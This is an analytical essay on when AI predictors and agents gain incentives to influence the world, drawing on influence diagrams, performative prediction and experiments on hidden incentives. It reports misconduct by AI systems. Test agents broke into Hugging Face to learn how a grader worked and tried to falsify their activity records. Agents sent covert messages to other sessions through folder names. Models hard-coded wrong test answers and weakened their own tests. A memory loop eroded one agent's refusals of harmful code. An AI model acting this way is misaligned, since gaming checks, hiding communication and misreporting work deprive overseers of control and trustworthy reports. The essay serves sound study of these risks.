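An analyst studying incentives in deployment has to specify what scores the outcome. One option is to apply the training score to what happens after deployment. If the shopkeeper's forecast earns a log score against actual sales, and stock affects sales, a path runs from the output through the order, the stock and the sales to the score, so the graph admits a control incentive on all three.

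Suppose the model is scored on two-token texts that it has sampled itself. An accurate model then has an expected loss of 1.040 nats, while the skewed model, which did worse in training, has an expected loss of 0.394. A model that always predicts and writes 0 has a loss of zero, so the best policy under this utility is to write perfectly predictable text.

Neither example shows what a model with fixed weights will do. In ordinary use nobody computes this score, and if an evaluator did, the number would not change the model's next output. The examples show only that a system would have the incentive if it optimised real-world accuracy. Offline training did not select the model to optimise that.

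A real-world score can shape later outputs even if the weights stay fixed. *Live-Evo* (2026) describes a system that updates an agent's memory from continuous real-world feedback, and tests it on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of forecasts about real events. The system adds a new experience to the memory only if it brings a statistically significant gain, so later forecasts depend on past scores. These updates optimise accuracy on real outcomes, but they create no control incentive on the events as long as the forecasts cannot affect them, which seems a safe assumption for a research benchmark.

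The utility can also come from a user or a prompt. *The Reasons that Agents Act* draws a chat as an influence diagram in which the model reads a prompt, $P$, and chooses a message, $D$, and the human replies, $H$:

$$P \to D \to H \to U.$$

In the paper's example, the chat starts with an instruction that GPT-4's goal is to make the user say "banana" once, and the utility is high if the user does. The user's reply lies on the path from GPT-4's message to the utility, so the graph admits a control incentive on that reply. In the gym example, if the utility is the user's place in the queue, the graph admits a control incentive on the other customer's reservation.

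Such a verdict depends on the goal the analyst writes down. The man at the gym wanted a better place, but he asked for the cancellation to be reversed straight away, so the stranger's reservation evidently mattered to him too. If the utility includes that concern, the graph still admits a control incentive on the reservation, but the best policy may be to leave it alone.

It also depends on whether the diagram shows the world as it is or as the system represents it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity challenges broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Each agent was supposed to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. According to Lu and Bengio, who draw on investigations by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR, the agents had found a way to calculate the codes without the exploits. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked,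 so that they could make their results look legitimate. In fact, the grader checked only the codes, so the true diagram has no arrow from an agent's activity record to its score, and therefore no control incentive on the record. Yet about 7% of the agents examined had tested, on a small scale, a way to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. A diagram would predict this only if it included the check on the record that the agents imagined.

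Finally, a surrounding program can supply the utility and do the optimising. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the program draws $n$ outputs from the model, scores each with a reward model (a model that estimates how good a response is), and releases the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of the model's outputs flatter the reader and flattery gets the highest score. With $n = 100$, the program releases a flattering output about 63% of the time, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, even though the language model's own probabilities haven't changed. Reward models are imperfect, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, the true quality of the released output inevitably rises at first and then falls as selection becomes stronger.

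The program's incentive to influence the world depends on when it computes the score. If the reward model scores each output before anyone reads it, the output's effects on the world cannot change its score. The graph therefore has no control incentive on the readers, however much the winning text influences them. If the program instead ranks outputs by what earlier readers clicked or bought, the readers' behaviour lies on the path from output to score.

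| Source of the utility | What optimises it while the weights stay fixed | Control incentive on the world |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Undefined |
| Training score on real outcomes | Nothing, unless the score feeds a memory or a selection step | Possible if outputs affect the outcomes |
| Goal of a user or prompt | The model, so far as it follows the instruction | Possible on anything between the output and the goal |
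| Score in a surrounding program | The program | Possible only if the score depends on effects of the outputs |

### Mechanism nodes and the adaptation test

In each of these diagrams, the analyst has assumed which node is the decision and what it optimises. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find out by experiment. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm passes this test because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water fails, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

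To make this precise, they add a mechanism node for each variable in the graph. A mechanism node stands for the rule by which a variable depends on its causes. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, $D$, which affects its position, $X$, which determines whether it gets the cheese, $U$. Because of ice, the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of only 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

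$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that someone changes the rule for the cheese, so that it is usually on the left. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The graph therefore gets an arrow from the mechanism of $U$ to the mechanism of $D$. Changing how the ice works can have the same effect, so there is also an arrow from the mechanism of $X$.

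The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that it plays many rounds of the game and learns from earlier ones. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the rounds, so the mouse can adapt to it, whereas a change to a variable happens in a single round, after the mouse has settled on its policy.

Two further experiments identify the decision and the utility. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese. This marks $D$ as a decision, because the rule for $D$ responds to other rules only for the sake of $D$'s effects. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. The cheese matters to it for its own sake, which marks $U$ as the utility. Kenton and colleagues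 prove that this procedure recovers the correct influence diagram under several assumptions, including that agents notice each change and respond optimally. If the experiments reveal no arrows between mechanisms, the procedure identifies no decisions or utilities, which is the expected result for a model whose policy cannot adapt.

The result depends on whether the experiment includes the process that created the system. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not.

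Language models can be tested in the same way. Suppose a model tidies an office's files by calling a tool named "archive", which moves old files into storage. Someone then changes the tool so that it deletes the files, but leaves its name and description alone. In a given context $c$, the model produces each output $a$ with probability $P_\theta(a \mid c)$. The weights $\theta$ are fixed and $c$ is the same until the first call to the changed tool, so the model is just as likely to make that call as before and shows no adaptation.

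If the experiment includes retraining, the answer depends on the training objective. Next-token prediction on the same fixed corpus would produce the same weights, apart from random variation, because the tool's new effect changes neither the labels nor the score. This training process does adapt to other changes, such as a different scoring rule, so it passes the test as a system that optimises predictive accuracy, but it does not adapt to what happens to the files. With reinforcement learning that rewards the model for keeping files intact, deletions would lower the reward, so training would produce weights that make the model avoid the tool. The diagram would then have an arrow from the tool's mechanism to the model's policy.

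A language model with fixed weights may also adapt if it can learn of the change from its context. If the model had read in the tool's description that the tool now deletes files, it might well have chosen another. *The Reasons that Agents Act* tested this kind of adaptation in GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help, since help was now guaranteed. In the banana game, GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation once the user had said "banana", but carried on if the user said "apple". When the researchers added to the instructions that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4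 first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

Whether this counts as adaptation depends on what one calls the policy. The model has adapted if its policy is what it does under one description of the situation, but not if its policy is the whole function from contexts to outputs, since the ambulance is then just another observation. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. In their thermometer example, the decision is the blueprint if the graph includes it, and the thermometer if the graph leaves the blueprint out.

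Adaptation to a description is also weaker evidence of a goal than adaptation to a change in the world. A model that continues text will often respond differently to different text, regardless of what its outputs cause. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the paper's test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. One possible control, which follows from the mouse experiments, is to tell the model in both conditions that nobody will receive its reply. If its answers still differed, the difference would probably not depend on the reply's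 expected effects.

### Optimisation within the context

A model can also adapt without a description of the change if its context contains the results of its earlier outputs. If the altered archive tool reports that it has deleted twelve files, the next call may be different. In general, if $c_k$ is the context in round $k$, $a_k$ the output and $r_k$ the feedback, then

$$c_{k+1} = (c_k, a_k, r_k).$$

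The weights are the same in every round, but the output probabilities $P_\theta(\cdot \mid c_k)$ can shift towards whatever the feedback favours.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, built a loop of this kind. They gave the model a numerical reward after each response and put all its earlier responses and rewards into the next prompt. The responses got better as the context grew, even when the same model produced the rewards. Such a loop can pass the adaptation test even though each call applies the same fixed function, because a different reward rule would lead to different later responses.

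The harmful version of this process is in-context reward hacking, in which a model exploits faulty or incomplete feedback over repeated attempts at improvement, without any change to its weights. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) traces the idea to Pan et al. (2024) and McKee-Reid et al. (2024), and studies it using programming problems with some incorrect tests. In its illustration, a model's first program passes all 16 hidden tests and both correct public tests, but fails two public tests whose expected answers are wrong. After seeing one of these failures, the model revises its program, which then passes that test but fails most of the hidden ones.

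Both open-weight and proprietary models gave up correct programs in this way. The models could not edit the tests, so they could satisfy the feedback only by changing the program. But a programmer who trusted a failing test might also conclude that the program was wrong. Stronger evidence of reward hacking is that some models hard-coded the wrong answer for that specific input, or broke a constraint stated in the problem. Chen and colleagues found that training on examples with wrong tests reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

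Their training method also shows that a model can improve its work over many rounds without a training incentive to influence later rounds. During training, the researchers gave the model recorded histories of at most three attempts and rewarded it only for the next program. The trained models still kept improving their programs when run for up to eight rounds.

*Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (2026) reports a similar problem when models write tests, run them and repair the ones that fail. After difficult failures, the models removed checks until the tests passed. For example, they checked that a result existed rather than that it was correct. Execution feedback during use had an effect like that of reinforcement learning in the MONA experiment. The request to repair a failing test already supplies a utility, which is for the test to pass, and weakening the test is one way to achieve it.

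Longer loops run through an agent's memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and their feedback, followed by a new request. In one, a user had been shot, and the medical agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had worked in the record over what the user or the business needed. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often.

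The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the cases test how a memory affects the next output, but not whether a model's own outputs would produce such a memory. They also simulated complete interactions, over 100 rounds in the customer service scenario, and report similar results. They preferred the written records for their main results because these gave more control.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B extract strategies from its own past work over three rounds. With these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and 20.6% of such requests succeeded, up from 0.6%. The strategies were for fixing software, and nothing in the set-up rewarded the agent for refusing less, so the change looks like a side effect of the loop rather than the result of a control incentive. The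 experiment only compared the agent with and without the strategies, so it does not show whether their content mattered or whether other text about coding would have had the same effect.

A program can combine memory with selection by keeping in the context only the outputs that a reward model scores highly. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) analyses such a method and warns that errors in the reward model can build up. Outputs that exploit an error are more likely to stay in the context, where they steer later outputs towards the same error.

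### The model or the whole system

Because of these loops, one could object to drawing a diagram of only the model. People deploy a system made up of a model, its instructions, memory and tools, and the program that connects them, often called a scaffold or harness. If the optimisation takes place in the loop, a diagram of the model alone will miss it.

The actor-critic example supports this objection, because the single-decision test gave a misleading result for the actor. Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser diagram that treats the actor and the critic as one agent that chooses actions for reward. This diagram shows a control incentive on both the state and the reward, as the pair's behavior would suggest. A language model inside a scaffold may be in the same position as the actor. Lu and Bengio treat the system's boundary as relative, so the system whose safety is in question may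 be a model alone or an agent that includes its own scaffold and controls. In one design they describe, the model only makes predictions, while the scaffold around it receives the goal and proposes the actions.

A system can change even when its model's weights are fixed. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) surveys systems that use feedback from their own runs to revise their harness (their instructions, memory and control logic) while the model stays the same. The single-decision test assumes that nothing else adapts, so an analyst has to draw such a harness as something that adapts rather than as an unchanging part of the environment.

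But widening the boundary can make the adaptation test less informative. If the boundary includes the developers, who can retrain or withdraw the model, almost any product will pass, just as the thermostat does when the test includes its designers. We can infer little from that result about what the product will do tomorrow. For a question about a single session, the diagram needs whatever can adapt during that session, such as the context and the selection program. For a question about the next year, it may also need the memory, the harness and any retraining. The objection is correct about claims that concern a system's behaviour in use. It does not affect the narrower claim that offline training gave the weights no incentive to influence the world, which holds for every system that contains the model.

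Even a diagram of the whole system can be too narrow if several systems share an environment. The agents in OpenAI's tests were supposed to work independently, but as early as May 2026 they discovered that they could leave notes for agents in other sessions in a shared service for installing software. After OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents began to write messages in the names of folders. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way. A separate diagram of each agent's model, memory and tools would have shown no path from one agent's output to another's context unless it also included the shared service.

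## Predictions that change the data they are scored on

In offline training, the label stays the same whatever the model predicts. Outside training, many predictions, once released, change the probability of what they predict. A bank may estimate that a loan applicant is likely to default and charge a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce such predictions, which it calls performative. It also mentions traffic forecasts, which affect the routes drivers take, and share price forecasts, which affect what traders buy and sell.

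In these cases the diagram of a single prediction gains an arrow from the prediction to the label, so two paths now lead to the score:

$$Q \to U, \qquad Q \to Y \to U.$$

The second path passes through the label, so the graph admits a control incentive on the label. A predictor can score better by matching the outcome more closely or by making the outcome easier to match. Whether training leads the predictor to do the latter depends on how the training program uses the score, which the graph does not show.

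### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a general-purpose forecasting machine that learns by comparing its predictions with what happens. People ask it about their own affairs and act on the answers. Its makers ask only for accuracy, and the characters debate whether it will start making self-fulfilling prophecies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks the machine whether a new café will still be open in a year. Customers, suppliers and the landlord all read the answer. If the machine announces a probability $p$, the café survives with probability

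$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

The café has a 10% chance if the announcement is 0 and a 90% chance if it is 1. A fixed point is an announcement that equals the chance it produces, so $f(p) = p$. The only fixed point here is 0.5.

With the log score, the expected score for announcing $p$ is

$$f(p)\ln p + (1-f(p))\ln(1-p).$$

| Announcement | Actual chance of survival | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
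| 0.037 | 0.130 | −0.460 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | −0.501 |
| 0.963 | 0.870 | −0.460 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | −0.506 |

The score is highest near 0.963 and at its mirror image, 0.037. The honest answer, 0.5, has the lowest score of any announcement between those two. At 0.5 the machine is perfectly accurate, but the café's fate is as uncertain as it can be. At 0.963 the machine overstates the café's chances by about nine percentage points, which lowers the score by about 0.07 nats, but the café's fate is much less uncertain, which raises it by about 0.31 nats. The machine would score just as well if it announced 0.037 and ruined the café.

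The machine meets the definition of a control incentive on the café's survival, as the graph suggests. Suppose it makes the optimal announcement of 0.963, but the café's fate is what it would have been had the machine announced 0.5. The café would then survive half the time, and the expected score for announcing 0.963 would fall from −0.460 to −1.667. The same holds for 0.037.

### Stable and optimal predictors

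To treat such cases in general, Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters $\theta$. Let $R(\theta, \phi)$ be the expected loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the data that a model with parameters $\phi$ brings about:

$$R(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}[\ell(Z;\theta)],$$

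where $Z$ is a data point and $\ell$ the loss. They define a model's performative risk as $R(\theta, \theta)$, its expected loss on the data that it brings about itself. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$R(\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}, \theta_{\mathrm{PO}}) \le R(\theta, \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the stable model brings about:

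$$R(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}, \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}) \le R(\theta, \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The two conditions differ only in the last argument. Changing the parameters changes both the predictions and the data in the first condition, but only the predictions in the second. For the café, 0.5 is stable, and 0.963 and 0.037 are optimal. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), stresses that in general neither property implies the other.

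The gap between the stable and optimal models is often smaller than in the café example. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends on a visible feature, with strength $\mu$, and on the model's prediction, with strength $\varepsilon$. With squared error as the loss, the stable parameter is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and the feature favours heads, the stable model correctly predicts a 75% chance of heads. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, but heads comes up 76.7% of the time.

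In practice, people respond to shifting data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues model this as repeated risk minimisation, in which each new model is the best one for the data that the last model brought about:

$$\theta_{t+1} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ R(\theta, \theta_t).$$

If the machine starts by announcing 0.9 for many similar cafés, 82% of them survive. A model trained on those results announces 0.82, after which 75.6% survive, and the next model announces 0.756. After $t$ rounds of retraining, the announcement is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8^t$, which is 0.543 after ten rounds and approaches 0.5.

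Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount) and the data are not too sensitive to the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam might send drivers elsewhere, so that $f(p) = 1-p$. Retraining from a forecast of 0.9 would then alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

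Perdomo and colleagues also give conditions under which stable and optimal models lie close together. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that in other cases a stable model can have a much higher loss than necessary, and they develop algorithms that minimise the performative risk directly. This is an improvement for someone who wants low losses and does not mind how the data change. But in the café example, such an algorithm would move the announcement from 0.5 to 0.963 or 0.037, and so act on the control incentive, which ordinary retraining does not act on.

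### Why ordinary gradients ignore the path

The same distinction applies to single updates. Differentiating the café's expected score gives two terms:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[U]}{dp} = \underbrace{\frac{f(p)-p}{p(1-p)}}_{\text{fit to the outcomes}} + \underbrace{f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{change in the outcomes}}.$$

At an announcement of 0.9, the first term is −0.889, which is negative because only 82% of the cafés survive. The second is 1.758, which is positive because a higher announcement would make survival more certain. Their sum is 0.869, so raising the announcement would improve the expected score.

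An ordinary gradient update uses only the first term. The training program treats the observed outcome as fixed and calculates how a slightly different announcement would have scored on it, but not how that announcement would have changed the outcome. Averaged over many cafés, the updates therefore lower the announcement from 0.9 towards 0.5.

With a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the program instead varies its announcements at random and makes the ones that scored well more likely. If announcements of 0.92 score better than announcements of 0.88, it reinforces them, whether the improvement came from better accuracy or from more predictable cafés. The update therefore includes both terms and moves the announcements towards 0.963. Both methods use the same score in the same causal diagram, but only the policy gradient exploits the path through the café's survival.

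Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse this difference in an appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Under suitable assumptions, ordinary gradient updates on sampled outcomes lead to fixed points, while policy gradients lead to performative optima. A system that learns to estimate the score of each possible announcement and then picks the one with the highest estimate also leads to performative optima. A search that ranks learning algorithms by accumulated score can have the same effect, even if every algorithm uses ordinary gradients, because it favours whichever one gains from influence. They add that training might not converge at all, and that a trained model might pursue a different objective on new predictions.

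Retraining can bring the Predict-O-Matic to a fixed point even if it doesn't understand that its announcements affect the cafés, because the effect is already in the data. A machine that did model itself might get to 0.5 in one step, by working out how people would respond to each answer. Even a rough model of itself could be enough, such as the observation that a certain machine's optimistic forecasts tend to help cafés. Finding the fixed point this way would still differ from pursuing the higher score at 0.963.

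### Scoring rules under influence

If the predictor does maximise its expected score, one possible remedy is a different scoring rule. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the log score, only an honest report maximises the expected score when the report cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues study how such rules behave when the report can affect the outcome. In their model, an expert knows how each report would change the probabilities, and a principal chooses the scoring rule without knowing this.

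The paper shows that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only fixed point is not the optimal report. This can happen even when a change in the report produces a smaller change in the probability. When the paper draws the relationship between reports and outcomes at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an optimal report is also a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

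The scoring rule does affect the size of the error. If squared error replaces the log score in the café example, the expected loss is $0.1 + 0.6p(1-p)$. The loss is highest (0.25) at the honest answer and lowest (0.1) at 0 and 1. The announcements that score best are therefore that the café is certain to survive or that it is certain to close, and each is wrong 10% of the time.

For squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound on the inaccuracy of an optimal report $p$:

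$$\lVert p - f(p) \rVert \le L_f\,\lVert p - u \rVert.$$

Here $p$ and $f(p)$ are vectors with a probability for each outcome, and $u$ gives every outcome the same probability. $L_f$ measures the predictor's influence as the largest ratio of a change in the outcome probabilities to the change in the report that caused it. The error is therefore small if the predictor has little influence. With two outcomes, their simulations reach the largest error the bound allows whenever the influence is 0.5 or less. At 0.5, that error is 25 percentage points.

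With two outcomes, a special rule can make the error as small as the principal likes, provided the principal knows a limit on the predictor's influence. But the rule is impractical because the penalty for a given error has to differ enormously between parts of the probability scale. The paper compares this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. It also proves that every rule with the same guarantee has this problem, and that the difference in penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

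With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the predictor has little influence, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. The researchers also simulated predictions with five outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated relationships between reports and results. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the optimal report was on average 0.100 away from the actual probabilities, and in a quarter of those runs it was more than 0.138 away.

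A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so this last result rules out simply changing the loss function as a general remedy. The result applies only when the predictor's output affects the label and something optimises the score through that effect, and offline training meets neither condition.

Competition between predictors might help where a new scoring rule for one predictor does not. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers several experts whose conditional predictions guide a decision, and proposes scoring them so that their scores sum to zero. An expert who makes the outcome easier for everyone to predict then gains nothing over the others.

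### Several fixed points

Accuracy may also leave open which of several outcomes occurs. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI reports a probability $p$, the probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

There are three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6, and to 0.9 from any above it. Each of these two forecasts matches the probability that results from it, and both have an expected log score of −0.325. But the bank will probably be safe if the forecast settles at 0.1, and will probably face a run if it settles at 0.9. Which of these happens depends on an arbitrary starting forecast.

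A system that optimises its score through its influence would avoid 0.6, because the outcome is less certain there. Even the special rule for two outcomes, which brings reports close to a fixed point, favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore treat honesty as only part of what a user should want. They say that an ideal predictor would not consider how to influence the world at all, and suggest using a less ideal one only where there is a single fixed point and it is good.

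*Conditioning Predictive Models* is more pessimistic. It treats a predictor that models the consequences of its own predictions as a serious safety problem, and gives the example of forecasting a share price that responds to the forecast. It compares this with a milder problem, in which a model takes the text it is continuing for its own output and so tries to predict itself. Any prediction is then correct, because the model outputs whatever it predicts. In the notation used here, $f(p) = p$, so every forecast is a fixed point. Such a model would be useless, so developers would have a commercial reason to correct it. A self-fulfilling forecast can be both accurate and useful to the person who asked for it, so the paper expects no similar commercial pressure to fix it.

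### Hidden incentives

A learner may ignore an opportunity for influence under one training method and take it under another. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. They say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. In the café example, the incentive is hidden under ordinary gradients and revealed under policy gradients.

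A learner may also fail to adopt a behaviour just because it is hard to learn. Two tests were designed to rule this out by being so simple that a learner should find whatever its training reveals.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero and the loss is the squared error, so zero is the best prediction for each in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance in the next round. Raising that prediction from zero to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected loss and removes the other number's variance from the next round's. A learner passes if it keeps predicting zero.

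The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by half a point in the current round and lowers it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained the agents to maximize only the current reward, so an agent passes if it defects.

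Learners with ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. The loss and rewards stayed the same, yet many learners in large populations failed both tests. They sacrificed current performance to make the next round easier. Failures became more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners to copy, and with shorter intervals, which give more chances to copy them.

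One explanation is that the outer selection step covers a longer period than the learner's own updates. A learner that cooperated in earlier rounds has a higher reward at selection, so its parameters are copied to other learners. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximised total reward over an interval. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only if the interval was longer than one round.

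Population-based training caused failures even with an interval of one round, so there had to be another mechanism too. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the selection step picks up a correlation between cooperating now and having a high reward, since an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too. In their example, five agents all cooperate and receive 0. If one switches to defection, it gets 0.5, and the program copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy gets 0.5, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, while the original gets −0.5. The program then replaces the original with a copy of that copy, so defection does not spread.

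They found the same mechanism in Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action and usually takes the better one. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly sees defection after defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. It can therefore estimate that cooperation is as good as defection, although defection is better after either previous move. The agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and these failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. Each failure began with one invented memory of defecting after a defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect.

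Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner between several copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's standing. Context swapping reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training and eliminated them in Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one round, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

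They also simulated a news recommender that learned to predict clicks, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that user type's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with population-based training caused larger changes than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60%, they caused smaller changes, so only fairly capable learners seem to have exploited the incentive.

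Context swapping did not help here. The researchers think it is unsuitable for this setting because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another. They also stress that they built the changes in users into the simulation. The experiment shows that a selection step can increase such changes, but not that real recommenders do this.

These experiments are from 2020, and their learners were tiny. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single parameter, and the recommender had one hidden layer of 100 units. The experiments cannot show how likely a language model is to exploit such an incentive. They do show that changing only the selection procedure can reveal one, so an analyst who looks only at the loss function may miss the incentive.

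### Text by earlier models in later corpora

Language models affect later training data mainly through the text they write. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about one in four crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures count pages, and the share in a training corpus may differ because developers filter what they collect. The pages come from many different models.

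Let $\theta_k$ be the weights of one generation of models, $A_k$ its outputs and $T_{k+1}$ the corpus for the next generation. The diagram contains the path

$$\theta_k \to A_k \to T_{k+1} \to U_{k+1},$$

where $U_{k+1}$ is the training score of the next generation. The verdict on offline training still holds for each generation separately, however much of the corpus earlier models wrote. The path runs from one generation's weights to a different generation's score, and it creates an incentive only if some process chooses $\theta_k$ for the sake of $U_{k+1}$.

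Later data can change a great deal without such a process. In the earlier example of next-token prediction, human writers followed a certain context with token A 70% of the time. Suppose that a model writes a quarter of the next corpus and samples A with its predicted probability, $p$. The share of A becomes

$$0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25p = 0.525 + 0.25p.$$

The fixed point is still 0.7, and a model that starts at 0.9 has successors at 0.75 and then 0.7125. If the program that generates text always picks the most likely token, the model writes A every time. A then appears 77.5% of the time in the next corpus and in every later one under the same conditions. The change comes entirely from the sampling method, and no step selected the model for causing it.

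In the version with ordinary sampling, a process that did optimise the later score would favour a prediction of about 0.77. This would improve the expected score from −0.611 to −0.603, a far smaller gain than in the café example. Even this gain overstates the incentive for a real developer, because the example assumes that a single model writes all the machine-made text.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a different concern, that a model trained on many AI-written articles may predict what an AI would write even when its user wants the work of a human expert. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and then completed "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". The problem may get worse as AI improves, because excellent work becomes evidence of an AI author. An exceptionally strong chess game, for example, almost certainly came from humans in 1990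 and from a machine by 2022. The paper considers removing AI text from the corpus, but warns that even a small remainder could teach the model that some of what it predicts comes from AI. AI text can therefore pass characteristics from one generation of models to the next, whether or not anyone selects for them.

### Updates, checkpoints and generations

A training process selects models for their effects on later data if it compares candidates after those effects have occurred, counts each candidate's effects towards that candidate's own score, and keeps the candidates that score best. Developers choose between candidates at several stages, and these conditions may hold at some stages but not others.

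Gradient updates on a fixed corpus do not meet the first condition, because the program computes each update before the model's outputs have any effect. If developers keep training a model on new text that its outputs have influenced, the updates still treat each label as given. They leave out the path through the label, as in the café example, though they may lead to a fixed point. Updates that reward a model for the approval or success its outputs bring about do include those effects in their signal.

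Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages of training, and choose one to release. If they compare checkpoints on text set aside beforehand, no checkpoint can improve its score by influencing the world. If they release each one for a trial and measure its accuracy, they may unintentionally select for influence.

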